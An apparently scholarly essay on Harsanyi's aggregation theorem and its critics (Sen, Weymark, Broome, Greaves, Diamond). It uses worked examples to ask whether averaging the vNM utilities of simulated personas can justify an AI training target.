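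This meets Sen's demand about the weights. He also demanded that individual utility have a meaning of its own, which bears on whether vNM utility measures welfare. The derivation still poses a problem for a developer because the rule takes utilities, not preferences, as its input. Swapping Ann's and Ben's utility functions is a fair test of impartiality only if one unit on her scale already matters as much as one unit on his.

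### Where the common unit comes in

Mongin specifies how much comparison between people his premises contain. He proves that, once only utilities matter, requiring the group to satisfy the independence axiom is equivalent to a condition called cardinality and unit comparability. Under this condition, the group's ranking stays the same if we multiply everyone's utilities by the same positive number or add a constant to any one person's. The ranking may change if we multiply Ben's utilities alone.

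A developer might also want that guarantee, so that the target would depend only on the personas' preferences and not on anyone's choice of scale. Mongin proves that any rule with this guarantee is a dictatorship, meaning that the group always follows the strict preferences of one particular individual. The example of Ann and Ben shows why. If both have positive weight, multiplying Ben's utilities by a large enough number changes the group's choice from the library to the skate park. A rule that is unaffected by such rescaling therefore has to ignore one of them.

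D'Aspremont and Mongin derive equal weights by holding everyone's preferences fixed and letting only the scales vary, over all the vNM functions that represent those preferences. Given a suitable neutrality condition and enough diversity among the individuals, strict Pareto, anonymity and the independence axiom yield an unweighted sum. Rescaling Ben's utility for the skate park from 0.6 to 2 switches the group's preference from the library to the skate park, although his own preferences stay the same. Preferences therefore don't contain the information about units that an unweighted sum requires. A persona's answers can't supply it by themselves. A statistical fit does assign each persona a scale, but that scale reflects how consistently the persona chooses.

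Harsanyi maintained that his theorem didn't depend on interpersonal comparisons. The philosopher John Broome replied that it does, because the group's preference has to be complete. A complete preference ranks options that help Ann at Ben's expense, and ranking those options involves comparing Ann's gain with Ben's loss. Broome still considers the theorem informative because it assumes only that some comparison is possible and derives the utilitarian way of making it. Mongin largely agrees, but he finds the assumption in several premises, including the one that the observer starts from utilities.

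He thinks the theorem works best as an argument against certain combinations of views. Someone who accepts the four conditions and strong Pareto cannot consistently give absolute priority to the worst-off, as John Rawls would, or refuse to compare people at all. So a developer who accepts them cannot consistently train a model to maximise the utility of whichever persona does worst. But these conditions still don't determine how Ann's unit of utility compares with Ben's.

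### Giving every persona the same range

A popular way to set the unit is to rescale each person's vNM utility function so that their worst outcome gets 0 and their best gets 1, and then add the rescaled utilities. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) named this rule and proved that only it satisfies a set of weakened versions of Kenneth Arrow's axioms. If the library and the skate park are the only outcomes, Ben's 0.6 becomes 1, and the two options tie.

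Arrow proved in 1951 that no acceptable rule for combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of conditions. One of them, a stricter version of Mongin's fourth condition, lets the group's ranking of two options depend only on how each individual ranks those two. *Belief-Averaging and Relative Utilitarianism* (Brandl 2020) gives an example of what this excludes. In our town, suppose the library gives Ann and Ben utilities (1, 0), the skate park (0, 1) and the hall (α, α), where α lies between 0 and 1. Whatever α is, Ann ranks the library first and the skate park last, and Ben does the reverse. Arrow's condition therefore requires the same group ranking for every α. But it seems reasonable to rank the hall last when α is close to 0 and both personas find it nearly worthless, and first when α is close to 1.

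Dhillon and Mertens replace the requirement that the group ignore how strong preferences are with a weaker condition about redundant outcomes. An outcome is redundant if everyone finds it exactly as good as some lottery over the other outcomes, as Ann and Ben did with the hall and the 40-40-20 lottery. As long as an outcome stays redundant, changes in people's preferences about it must not affect how the group ranks the other outcomes.

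Peitler and Schlag derive the same rule from axioms closer to Arrow's, and their proof shows where the equal weights come from. They consider outcomes that are best for one person and worst for everyone else, such as the library for Ann and the skate park for Ben. Anonymity and their other axioms imply that the group must be indifferent between such outcomes. On the 0–1 scale, the group utility of the library is Ann's weight and that of the skate park is Ben's, so the two weights are equal.

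Their proof requires at least 2n + 4 possible outcomes for n people. With fewer than 2n + 1, rules other than relative utilitarianism also satisfy the axioms. Mazeika and colleagues list 373 outcomes, so the theorem would cover a panel of up to 184 personas, and with 187 or more, other rules would also satisfy the axioms. Aouad and colleagues use a panel of 200, which would be too large for that list.

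Equal weights don't strictly require many profiles. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, return to Harsanyi's single profile and add an impartiality axiom. It applies when two people disagree about p and q while everyone else is indifferent. If their preferences are equally strong, the group must be indifferent as well. They measure strength as a difference on the 0–1 scale. If moving from q to p gains Ann 0.3 and costs Ben 0.3, then

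$$0.3\,w_A - 0.3\,w_B = 0$$

and the weights are equal. Mongin had claimed that this was impossible without a condition linking different profiles, and Karni and Weymark seem right that the claim was too strong. Their theorem does assume independent prospects, however, which large panels cannot satisfy.

In *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, Börgers and Choo (2017) start from the planner's choices. Suppose a developer is indifferent about a change that raises the chance of Ann's favourite outcome over her least favourite by ten percentage points and lowers the chance of Ben's by five. On the 0–1 scale, this indifference reveals that the developer gives Ben twice Ann's weight. Relative utilitarianism is the only rule that satisfies three axioms about such trade-offs. But a developer who rejects one of the axioms can use unequal weights without contradicting Harsanyi's theorem.

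### What the common range costs

*Fair Utilitarianism* says that 0–1 scaling has been proposed many times and criticised almost as often. One difficulty is that the scale depends on which outcomes are listed. Peitler and Schlag discuss Pearce's example of five kindergarten children. Under option x, four of them get 1,001 toys each and the fifth dies of an illness. Under option y, the four get 1,000 toys each and the fifth is cured.

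If x and y are the only outcomes on the list, each child's worse outcome gets a utility of 0 and the better one gets 1. An extra toy then counts as much as a life, and x has the higher total, 4 to 1. If the list also contains outcomes in which each of the other children dies, the extra toy adds almost nothing to a child's utility, and y has the higher total.

Peitler and Schlag use the example to argue that a planner should consider outcomes that are not currently available. They warn that a related rule, in which the planner chooses the relevant outcomes, could justify nearly any decision. The example also shows how much power someone has when they choose which outcomes to list. On a persona panel, the developer makes that choice. Adding a catastrophe that only some personas dread would compress those personas' other utilities and so reduce their influence on everyday questions.

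Setting equal ranges also ignores real differences in how much people have at stake. A persona that is nearly indifferent to everything on the list gets the same range as one whose life depends on the outcome. Karni and Weymark accept this. They treat people as if all had the same capacity for well-being, "even if they do not", and follow the economist Lionel Robbins in calling this an ethical principle, not a scientific finding. This is a respectable argument for equal weights in a mean-utility target, but it adds a fairness premise to Harsanyi's theorem.

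Utilities can also be put in other common units, and the choice of unit can change which policy ranks higher. Peitler and Schlag compare 0–1 scaling with consumer surplus, which measures everyone's gains in money. In their example, a monopolist charges students $20 and adults $35, but charges everyone $30 if the law forbids separate prices.

| | Separate prices | One price |
|---|---|---|
| Students' surplus | $10,000 | $2,500 |
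| Adults' surplus | $61,250 | $80,000 |
| Total surplus | $71,250 | $82,500 |
| Students' utility, 0–1 scale | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| Adults' utility, 0–1 scale | 0.25 | 0.33 |

The single price is better when utility is measured in money. When utility is measured on the 0–1 scale, where a group's best possible outcome is to get the good at cost, separate prices are better if there are as many students as adults. Both methods add up utilities that represent the same preferences.

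### A panel that permits every target

A large, varied panel restricts the target very little, and even a panel of four can permit every target. Consider four personas and three possible carbon taxes:

| Outcome | Eve | Fay | Gus | Hal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: a high carbon tax | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| y: a low carbon tax | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| o: no carbon tax | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Eve wants the highest possible tax and Fay wants the lowest. Gus wants a low tax and dislikes both extremes equally, while Hal considers a low tax the only bad option.

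Suppose we move from any lottery q to any lottery p, and the three probabilities change by dₓ, d_y and d_o, which add up to zero. Eve's expected utility changes by dₓ + 0.5d_y, and Fay's changes by the same amount with the opposite sign. Gus's changes by d_y and Hal's by −d_y. If nobody loses, dₓ + 0.5d_y and d_y must both be zero. Then dₓ and d_o are also zero, and p and q are the same lottery. So for any two different lotteries, somebody on the panel prefers the first and somebody else prefers the second.

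Strong Pareto therefore never applies to two different lotteries, and every group preference that obeys expected utility satisfies it. By Harsanyi's theorem, every possible target must then be a sum of the four utilities with positive weights. We can also find the weights directly. Let T be any target, with T(o) set to 0. The weights need to satisfy

$$w_{Eve} - w_{Fay} = T(x), \qquad w_{Gus} - w_{Hal} = T(y) - \tfrac{1}{2}T(x)$$

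and positive numbers with the required differences always exist.

For instance, suppose a developer wants a target of 1 for the high tax, 10 for the low tax and 0 for no tax. Weights of 2, 1, 10.5 and 1 for Eve, Fay, Gus and Hal give totals of 3, 12 and 2, and subtracting the constant 2 leaves 1, 10 and 0. Another developer wants the opposite target of −1, −10 and 0. Swapping Eve's weight with Fay's and Gus's with Hal's gives totals of 11.5, 2.5 and 12.5, and subtracting 12.5 leaves −1, −10 and 0. Both targets satisfy expected utility and unanimity, and both give every persona a positive weight.

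With equal weights, each outcome has a total of 2, so the model would rank all three taxes equally. Relative utilitarianism gives the same result, because each persona's utilities already run from 0 to 1. But if the developer stretches Gus's scale by 1%, the low tax gets the highest total. The ranking on this panel depends entirely on the weights and scales, not on Harsanyi's premises.

The same thing happens without opposed pairs if there are three personas who each care about only one of the three outcomes and each have a different favourite. Any change in the lottery that helps one of them must hurt another.

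### When the weights are not unique

In the four-persona panel, adding 4 to both Eve's and Fay's weights raises every outcome's total by 4, which changes no choice. Weights of 5, 5, 1 and 1 therefore give the same target as weights of 1, 1, 1 and 1, even though the first set counts Eve and Fay five times as much as Gus and Hal. An auditor who had the personas' utilities and the finished target could not tell which weights the developer had used.

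The same ambiguity arises on any panel with at least as many personas as outcomes. The developer can still choose equal weights and compute the mean, but no one can tell from the target alone whether it treats the personas equally. Opposed preferences are also a problem for the axioms. Peitler and Schlag note that Dhillon and Mertens's theorem gives no formula for a profile in which some individuals have identical or opposite preferences.

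Near-duplicates cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose Ann gives the library, the skate park and no change utilities of 1, 0 and 0, and Abe gives them 1, 0.01 and 0. If the target's utilities are 2, 0.01 and 0, Ann and Abe each have a weight of 1. If the target's utility for the skate park were 0.015, Abe's weight would be 1.5 and Ann's 0.5. The weights are still unique, but an error of 0.005 in one utility turns equal weights into a ratio of three to one. Utilities fitted to noisy answers will often have larger errors.

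Duplicates also matter when the developer fixes the weights in advance. If three of four personas share the utility function U and the fourth has V, the mean is 0.75U + 0.25V, so U has three times the weight of V even though each persona counts equally. Anonymity doesn't prevent this, because it governs how a rule treats the members of a panel, not who gets onto it. Mazeika and colleagues assigned their profiles to the Democratic and Republican parties with equal odds. If a developer averaged utilities over a panel drawn this way, each party would have about half the total weight. Odds of 60 to 40 would produce a different target, even if every Democrat and every Republican answered as before.

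## Is the weighted sum a sum of welfare?

Harsanyi's theorem adds up vNM utilities, which describe how people would choose between lotteries. Utilitarianism adds up welfare, or how well people's lives go. Harsanyi thought his theorem supplied an argument for utilitarianism that its early proponents had lacked. Hilary Greaves notes in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Jeremy Bentham told his readers to sum an act's good and bad effects over everyone it affects, but never said why they should add. If Harsanyi was right, the moral case for doing the most good would also support a mean-utility target. In papers of 1976, 1977 and 1986, Sen denied that the theorem supports utilitarianism, and Weymark developed the objection in 1991.

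### The objection

Suppose we can measure Ann's and Ben's welfare on a common scale, and each person's vNM utility is the square root of their welfare. Option a gives Ann a welfare of 9 and Ben 0. Option b gives each of them 4.

| Option | Welfare (Ann, Ben) | Total welfare | vNM utility (Ann, Ben) | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 9, 0 | 9 | 3, 0 | 3 |
| b | 4, 4 | 8 | 2, 2 | 4 |

Total welfare is higher under a, but the sum of utilities is higher under b. Ann and Ben are cautious about their own welfare, which is not irrational. Ann, for example, is indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and a coin flip between 16 and 0, although the coin flip gives her 8 on average.

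Different weights don't remove the conflict. The weighted sum ranks a above b if Ann's weight is more than twice Ben's. But total welfare also ranks a′, the mirror image of a in which Ben has 9 and Ann 0, above b, and the weighted sum matches that ranking only if Ben's weight is more than twice Ann's. So a group that maximises total welfare has to break one of Harsanyi's premises. Since it prefers both a and a′ to b, it must also prefer a coin flip between them to b if it obeys expected utility theory. Yet Ann and Ben both prefer b, which gives each of them a utility of 2, to the coin flip, which gives each an expected utility of 1.5.

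*The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem* (Fleurbaey and Mongin, 2015) collects Sen's statements of his objection to Harsanyi. Sen accepted the mathematics but objected that Harsanyi had "no independent concept of individual utilities", so the theorem could not show that social welfare was the sum of such utilities. He called the result "primarily a representation theorem".

Weymark's version concerns the choice of numbers. We could also describe Ann's preferences by the square of her expected utility, which is the guaranteed level of welfare that would be as good for her as the lottery. These numbers rank lotteries in the same order as before. In terms of them, the group's preferences are unchanged, but it now maximises √V₁ + √V₂, which is not a weighted sum of V₁ and V₂. Weymark concluded that whether the formula is linear has no ethical significance, because its linearity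 depends on using vNM representations and "the use of such representations is arbitrary".

The theorem still has ethical content on this view. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk point out that it ties a group's attitude to inequality to the individuals' attitude to risk. The group prefers (4, 4) to (9, 0) for much the same reason that Ann would take 4 for certain over a coin flip between 9 and 0. Prioritarians, who think that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is, can therefore accept all of Harsanyi's premises. A developer who adds up vNM utilities may be following utilitarianism or prioritarianism, and can't determine which from the theorem.

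### Harsanyi's reply

Harsanyi answered that a vNM utility function shows how strongly a person wants things. He developed this view in his 1977 essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour", reprinted in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982). On his account, a person gambles at poor odds because the prize matters a lot to them and the stake matters little. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give the example of someone who likes coconuts least but would swap a strawberry for a slim chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. That person apparently likes bananas much more than strawberries.

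This is plausible as long as the person doesn't mind risk as such. But Ann could be indifferent between 4 for certain and a coin flip between 16 and 0 for two reasons. Getting 16 may be only twice as good for her as getting 4, or it may be four times as good and she may dislike risking her welfare. She makes the same choices either way, so we can't tell which explanation is right from her choices between lotteries, however many we observe.

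To rule out the second, Harsanyi needs what Broome calls Bernoulli's hypothesis, that one prospect is at least as good for a person as another exactly when its expected welfare is at least as great. If the hypothesis holds, welfare is a vNM utility, so a person's welfare and utility can differ only in zero and unit. Broome finds the hypothesis implausible at first sight. It implies that keeping your current welfare is exactly as good for you as a coin flip that either doubles it or reduces it to zero.

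Harsanyi didn't defend such a premise in his published reply to Sen, which Greaves quotes. He said that if we represent each person's interests by their vNM utility when we choose policies, refusing to call that utility welfare is a "cumbersome camouflage operation". But Sen was asking whether vNM utility does represent people's interests.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk offer a better argument from impartiality. Suppose that two outcomes are equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare. Let Ann's utility be the square root of her welfare, and let Ben be neutral about risk, so that his utility is k times his welfare. If one of them has a welfare of 9 and the other has 0, total utility is 3 when Ann has the 9 and 9k when Ben has it. These outcomes are equally good only if k is 1/3. But if the welfare levels are 4 and 0, that k gives a total of 2 when Ann has the 4 and 4/3 when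 Ben has it, so no k works for both cases. Impartiality and Harsanyi's premises together therefore require everyone to have the same attitude to risk, and neutrality seems the natural one because it is symmetrical.

The argument has some force if the utilities describe what is good for people, since there might be one correct attitude to risk. It has much less if they describe what people would choose, because a cautious pensioner and a day trader would accept different gambles, and an accurate panel of simulated people would reproduce that difference. For such a panel, the argument supports Sen, because no weighted sum of the panel's vNM utilities could treat the pensioner's welfare and the trader's impartially.

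### Broome and Greaves on the meaning of welfare

Sen's objection assumes a welfare scale that vNM utility could fail to match. In a dialogue he wrote in 1976, one speaker asks the other what his welfare numbers stand for if they aren't vNM utilities, and the other replies that they reflect his introspection. Broome doubts that introspection gives us so much, arguing that we have a fair grasp of which of two things is better for someone but no clear concept of how much better. Expected utility can supply that concept. If a coin flip between a banana and a coconut is exactly as good for you as an apple, we can define the step in goodness from coconut to apple as equal to the step from apple to banana. On this view Bernoulli's hypothesis is a definition, so no evidence about welfare could refute it.

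Greaves's defence of Harsanyi is close to this. She compares "welfare" with the word "big" as movers might use it of cubic packages. They can all agree which of two packages is bigger, but if one mover says a package is twice as big as another, she might mean twice the side length, twice the face area or twice the volume, and ordinary usage doesn't settle which. Similarly, she suggests, the way people used "welfare" before decision theory settled which lives were better than others but only partly settled by how much. If both the 9-4-0 scale and the 3-2-0 scale are acceptable ways of making the word precise, the claim that option a contains more total welfare than option b is neither true nor false. Harsanyi was then free to choose the vNM scale, much as a physics textbook may define "mass" as rest mass, and his theorems show that utilitarianism in this sense follows from his premises.

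She says that her case for "welfare" being indeterminate in this way is tentative. She considers rival scales, such as counting the just-distinguishable steps between two states of happiness or measuring whatever in the brain produces happiness. A physical scale might be more natural, but a count of firing neurons might have no connection with what matters to people. The vNM scale must have some connection, because it comes from rankings of what is better for them. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk add scales that health economists use, such as the time trade-off method, in which a state scores 1/n if n years in it are as good as one year in good health. This method assumes, contestably, that the value of a life is the sum of the values of its years.

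In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, Weymark (2005) reconsiders a proposal of this kind by Broome and Mathias Risse. He grants that it identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he doesn't accept that it answers their criticism.

Even if Greaves is right, calling the sum "welfare" gives the developer's target no support beyond what the premises already gave it. On her account, Harsanyi and a prioritarian disagree only about words if he calls his sum a sum of welfare and the prioritarian describes the same ranking on another scale. Greaves also takes each individual's ranking to be a ranking of what is better *for that person*. She notes that this matches the person's preferences only if welfare consists in getting what one prefers, so a developer who works from personas' preferences needs that further claim.

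### A utilitarian who accepts Harsanyi's premises

Fleurbaey and Mongin respond to Sen by supplying the independent concept of welfare that he found missing. They imagine a classical utilitarian who ranks riskless outcomes by total welfare. For each person, her welfare numbers rank outcomes in the same order as that person's vNM utility, but the gaps between outcomes may differ in size. Their key assumption is that she can extend her ranking to lotteries while obeying expected utility and Pareto indifference.

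Harsanyi's theorem now applies to her. Her own vNM utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' vNM utilities. It is also some increasing function f of total welfare, while each person's weighted vNM utility is some increasing function of that person's welfare z. Therefore

$$f(z_1 + \dots + z_n) = f_1(z_1) + \dots + f_n(z_n)$$

If one unit of welfare moves from Ann to Ben, the total on the left stays the same, so Ben's term must rise by exactly as much as Ann's falls. This holds whatever levels they start from, so a unit of welfare must add the same amount at every level. Given continuity and a rich enough set of outcomes, each function is therefore a straight line. The welfare numbers were thus already vNM utilities, and any other group preference that satisfies Harsanyi's premises maximises a weighted sum of them, possibly with unequal weights.

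The key assumption excludes the square-root example. If we add an option c that gives both people a welfare of 0, then a lottery with a 75% chance of b and a 25% chance of c gives each of them an expected utility of 1.5, the same as the coin flip between a and a′. Pareto indifference would therefore make the utilitarian indifferent between the two lotteries. But she ranks a and a′ above b, and b above c, so if she maximizes expected utility, she must prefer the coin flip. She therefore can't extend her ranking to lotteries in a way that satisfies both conditions, as Fleurbaey and Mongin require.

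They say that Harsanyi could not consistently reject the assumption, and that they know of no other utilitarian theorist who would. They think the serious way to avoid the conclusion is to reject expected utility or the Pareto principle for the group, and that this has nothing to do with what utility means. This is a good reply to the charge that the theorem is irrelevant to utilitarianism, because anyone who wants to maximise total welfare and accepts Harsanyi's premises has to measure welfare by vNM utility. It doesn't follow that the utilities of any given panel measure welfare, since someone who starts from a different measure of welfare can reject a premise instead. Greaves, discussing an earlier manuscript of the paper, objects that the added welfare symbols are "just so much uninterpreted mathematics" until someone explains what they refer to.

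The version of the result for lotteries over an arbitrary list of outcomes also assumes independent prospects, a condition that large panels cannot satisfy. Fleurbaey and Mongin extend the version for riskless outcomes to less varied populations, but in that extension the weights may not be unique, and some may be negative even under strong Pareto.

### Which preferences go into the sum?

So far we have assumed that Ann's preferences concern her own life, but people also have preferences about other people's lives and about how society should run. In 1955 Harsanyi separated a person's ethical preferences, which rest on impersonal considerations alone, from their subjective preferences, which may rest on self-interest or anything else. In the 1977 essay he built social utility from personal preferences, weighting everyone's equally. On his account, an ethical preference is a person's conclusion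 about what is best for society after considering everyone's personal preferences. Since that conclusion results from the sum, it shouldn't also be counted in it.

Harsanyi excluded antisocial preferences altogether, naming sadism, envy, resentment and malice. He argued that our duty to satisfy other people's preferences comes from goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help them hurt another.

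Persona panels generally don't make these distinctions, and Mazeika and colleagues' questions mix private goods with public policy. A simulated nurse in Ohio who chooses a kayak over ten dollars is presumably saying what she would like to have. If she chooses a carbon tax over a government shutdown, she may be thinking of her own bills, but she is more likely making a political judgement, especially since the prompt has told her which party she belongs to. A utility function fitted to all her answers puts both kinds of preference on one scale.

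Adding up such functions can count the same interest more than once. Suppose Ann would gain 3 units from the library opening on Sundays, Ben would gain 4 from a skate park, and their neighbour Ivy would use neither. The sum of their personal utilities is 4 for the skate park and 3 for the library. But suppose Ivy answers as a citizen, and cares about Ann's gain as much as Ann does and not at all about Ben's. The library's total then rises to 6, because Ann's gain is counted in both her own answer and Ivy's.

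In general, let Uᵢ be person i's personal utility, and suppose that each person reports a utility Vᵢ that includes concern for others, where cᵢⱼ is how much i cares about j's interests:

$$V_i = U_i + \sum_{j \ne i} c_{ij}\,U_j \qquad\text{so}\qquad \sum_i V_i = \sum_j \Big(1 + \sum_{i \ne j} c_{ij}\Big)U_j$$

An unweighted sum of the reports therefore weights each person's interests by 1 plus the total concern others have for them. This double counting is harmless if everyone cares equally about everyone else, because the weights are then equal, but when concern is uneven, popular people count for more. A weight can even be negative. If Ben and Ivy resent Ann and each put a weight of −0.6 on her interests, her total weight is 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The target would then favour closing the library on Sundays even if keeping it open cost nothing.

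Harsanyi's theorem does not exclude any of this. Each reported utility is a weighted sum of vNM utilities, so it also satisfies the expected utility axioms. Strong Pareto doesn't rule out closing the library against Ann's interests, because Ben and Ivy prefer it closed. All the premises hold, and each persona's report has a weight of exactly 1. But the theorem's positive weights apply only to the reports, and Ann's interests end up with a negative weight.

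If every persona reported a purely ethical preference, each report would be that persona's estimate of what is best for everybody, and averaging the reports would pool opinions rather than add up welfare. That might be sensible, because many judges tend to do better than one, but Harsanyi's theorem doesn't address that.

A developer could ask each persona only about its personal preferences, such as which option would be better for its own household. But the nurse has hardly any personal stake in global poverty, and her view of it may be just what the developer wants to know. Removing only antisocial preferences, as Harsanyi proposed, would keep her compassionate ones but require somebody to decide which preferences are antisocial.

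Either kind of filtering also changes what unanimity means. Sen and Williams describe a Mr A who doesn't want to read a certain book and wants even more for Ms B not to read it. Suppose we add that Ms B would enjoy reading the book, but would enjoy even more the thought of Mr A having to read it. Both then prefer that he reads it rather than she. If we count only each person's preference about their own reading, it's better that she reads it, so a target built from the filtered preferences overrules their unanimous answer. The target still respects unanimity among the filtered preferences, and Harsanyi's theorem applies to those, but the developer can no longer say that the target never goes against what the whole panel says.

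Sen and Williams also doubt that a person's preferences, even those about only their own life, reliably show what is valuable for them. Someone under an oppressive regime may lack the courage to desire freedom, and a persona that imitated them well would not express that desire either.

### A compromise that makes no claim about welfare

A designer might reply that she never meant to measure welfare. The personas disagree, the model needs one consistent set of values, and she wants a compromise that doesn't go against anything they all agree on. She can set aside Sen and Weymark's objection because Harsanyi's premises don't mention welfare. If she accepts those premises for her panel, her target must be a weighted sum. Double counting isn't an error for her either, because she wants to combine the personas' views, which include their political judgements. She can therefore ignore Broome's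 and Greaves's arguments too.

The designer can no longer give the utilitarian's answer to people who come off worse. Suppose the target favours the library and Ben asks why he can't have his skate park. A utilitarian can tell him that Ann gains more than he loses. The designer can tell him that the target is consistent and that no alternative suits everybody better, but she could say the same to Ann about a target that favoured the skate park. For the panel of four personas and three carbon taxes, she could say it about every possible target.

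If the numbers don't measure welfare, the designer also needs a new reason to weight personas equally. Utilitarians weight people equally because an equal amount of welfare matters equally, whoever has it. The designer could appeal instead to the principle that every persona should have the same say. But this is a principle about political equality, and it may support giving each persona one vote as readily as averaging their utilities.

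Finally, she has to explain why a persona's willingness to gamble should affect the compromise. Suppose each persona's utilities for options a, a′ and b are put on a scale from 0 to 1. If Ann and Ben are neutral about risk, b has a utility of 0.44 for each of them and a total of 0.89, so it loses to a and a′, which each total 1. If their utility is the square root of welfare, b has a utility of 0.67 for each and a total of 1.33, so it wins. Ann and Ben differ only in their attitude to risk between the two cases; they rank the options in the same order, and each option does them the same good. The change in the result made sense to Harsanyi because he took it to show that b mattered more to them. A designer who makes no claim about welfare or strength of preference can't use that explanation. She might still argue that a compromise among cautious people should be cautious, but she would have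 to defend that as a separate principle.

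## Must the panel's target obey expected utility?

Even a designer who makes no claim about welfare relies on the premise that the target obeys expected utility. The economist Peter Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, challenged this premise with an example about fairness. A government has one indivisible good and two people with equal claims to it. It can give the good to the first person or toss a fair coin for it. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives the second person a "fair shake". Mongin and Pivato note that Robert Strotz had published much the same example by 1958, but Diamond was the one who used it against Harsanyi.

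In our town, the library (x) gives Ann and Ben utilities of (1, 0) and the skate park (y) gives them (0, 1). Let L be a coin toss between the two. Suppose the group treats Ann and Ben alike and is therefore indifferent between x and y. By independence, it must stay indifferent if we mix each option half and half with x. Mixing x with x gives x, and mixing y with x gives L. So the group must be indifferent between x and L, and cannot prefer the coin toss.

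Mongin and Pivato show that the argument also works with statewise dominance in place of full independence. Statewise dominance says that one option is at least as good as another if it turns out at least as well however the coin lands. L leads to x on heads and y on tails, and y is just as good as x, so L is just as good as x. Anyone who sides with Diamond must therefore accept that a lottery can be better than every outcome it might produce.

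Epstein and Segal (1992) accept this in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions* and give reasons for it. After a ship sank in 1841, a seaman called Holmes helped to force passengers out of an overloaded longboat. The judge at his trial held that the crew should have drawn lots, because a draw puts people with equal rights on an equal footing and guards against partiality. A developer who follows expected utility can account for partiality by counting favouritism among the bad effects of letting officials choose, but can't account for equal footing, because that means valuing the equal chance itself.

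### Harsanyi's and Broome's replies

Harsanyi replied in 1975 that people who choose for a whole society should be no less rational than people who choose for themselves. Sen answered that this assumes an answer to the question in dispute, which is what rationality requires. Mark Machina's example supports Sen. A mother has a present for one of her two children and would rather draw lots than pick one herself. Her preference violates the independence axiom, but it is hard to say what mistake she is making.

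Harsanyi also argued that a natural lottery has already taken place, because accidents of birth and life history distribute talent and luck at random. He asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be any fairer. Epstein and Segal agree that the natural lottery can count, but they deny that this makes other lotteries worthless. Suppose surgeons could swap organs without risk or cost. When someone's kidneys fail, society could let that person bear the loss, or it could pick another citizen at random and force a swap. The two policies are equally good if we sum utilities. Epstein and Segal's own rule ranks the forced swap lower, because everyone has already run the same risk and a second lottery would undo the result of a fair one.

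Broome's reply keeps both the preference for the coin toss and the axioms. If it is unfair to deny Ben a chance, he argued, the unfairness belongs in the description of the outcome. "The library opens after a fair toss" and "the library opens and Ben never had a chance" are different outcomes. Suppose that having no chance costs the loser 0.1 units of utility. Choosing the library outright gives (1, −0.1), a total of 0.9, and choosing the skate park outright gives the same total. The toss leads to (1, 0) or (0, 1), a total of 1 either way. The toss now has the higher total, and preferring it doesn't violate independence, because it is no longer a mixture of the two outright choices.

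Critics object that this move lets us remove any violation of independence by describing the outcomes more finely, so the axiom rules out nothing. Broome replies that we should treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. This restriction is sensible, but it means we must decide whether a fair toss is a good enough reason for a preference before we can use the axioms to judge whether Diamond was right.

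The finer descriptions are also hard to reconcile with the theorem, which covers every lottery over the listed outcomes. That includes a lottery that gives "the library opens after a fair toss" for certain, which is impossible because a fair toss could have gone the other way.

On a persona panel, Broome's reply works only if the personas care whether the procedure was fair. If neither Ann nor Ben cares whether anyone tossed a coin, Pareto indifference requires the group to be indifferent too. To rely on the reply, a developer would have to ask personas about fair and unfair routes to the same result and find that their answers differ. Outcomes such as "a free kayak" don't include how someone got the kayak, so a target built from them can't reward a fair procedure.

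Some philosophers think Diamond's objection fails without any redescription. Eyal, in *Against Fair Chances*, denies that fairness applies to chances and holds that equalising people's prospects has no value in itself. On his view, the coin toss gives Ben nothing of value unless he wins it.

### Equal chances or equal results

Sen also objected that a sum ignores how utility is spread among people. (He doubted that these utilities measure welfare too, but this example assumes they do.) The small hall (z) gives Ann and Ben 0.4 each, for a total of 0.8. The library has a higher total, 1, even though Ann gets all of it and Ben gets nothing.

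Multiplying utilities is one way to penalize inequality, since two people with utilities of 1 and 0 have a product of 0, while two people with 0.4 each have a product of 0.16. With lotteries, however, it matters whether we multiply before or after taking expectations.

| Option | Expected utility (Ann, Ben) | Mean | Multiply in each outcome, then take expectations | Take expectations, then multiply |
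|---|---|---|---|---|
| x: library | 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| y: skate park | 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| z: hall | 0.4, 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| L: toss between x and y | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

If we multiply first, the target obeys expected utility, because it gives each outcome a number and then averages those numbers. But it ranks the hall above the toss, although both panel members, Ann and Ben, prefer the toss.

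If we take expectations first, the target agrees with both personas about the toss and the hall. It also ranks the toss above the library and the skate park, as Diamond wanted. But it breaks independence, because it is indifferent between the library and the skate park yet prefers a mixture of them to either.

The mean avoids both faults, but it ranks the library, the skate park and the toss equally, and all three above the hall. Maximin, which maximises the utility of whoever does worst, has the same problem as the product. If we apply it to each outcome, the hall scores 0.4 and the toss 0, but if we apply it to expected utilities, the toss scores 0.5 and the library and the skate park each score 0.

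Harsanyi's theorem implies that any formula other than a weighted sum violates either expected utility or Pareto indifference. Harsanyi thought egalitarians should give up the Pareto condition, but warned that they would then often put equality ahead of people's good. In the example, they would build the hall even though both of the people it was meant to treat fairly opposed it.

Egalitarians also disagree about what should be equal. Mongin and Pivato take an example from Matthew Adler and Chris Sanchirico. One policy gives Ann 3 and Ben 1 whatever happens. Another gives 4 to the winner of a coin toss and 0 to the loser. The toss makes their prospects equal, since each can expect 2 on average, but it leaves a larger gap once the coin has landed. Adler and Sanchirico prefer to judge equality by the results, which typically supports spending more to prevent disasters that threaten everyone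 slightly but strike a few people very hard.

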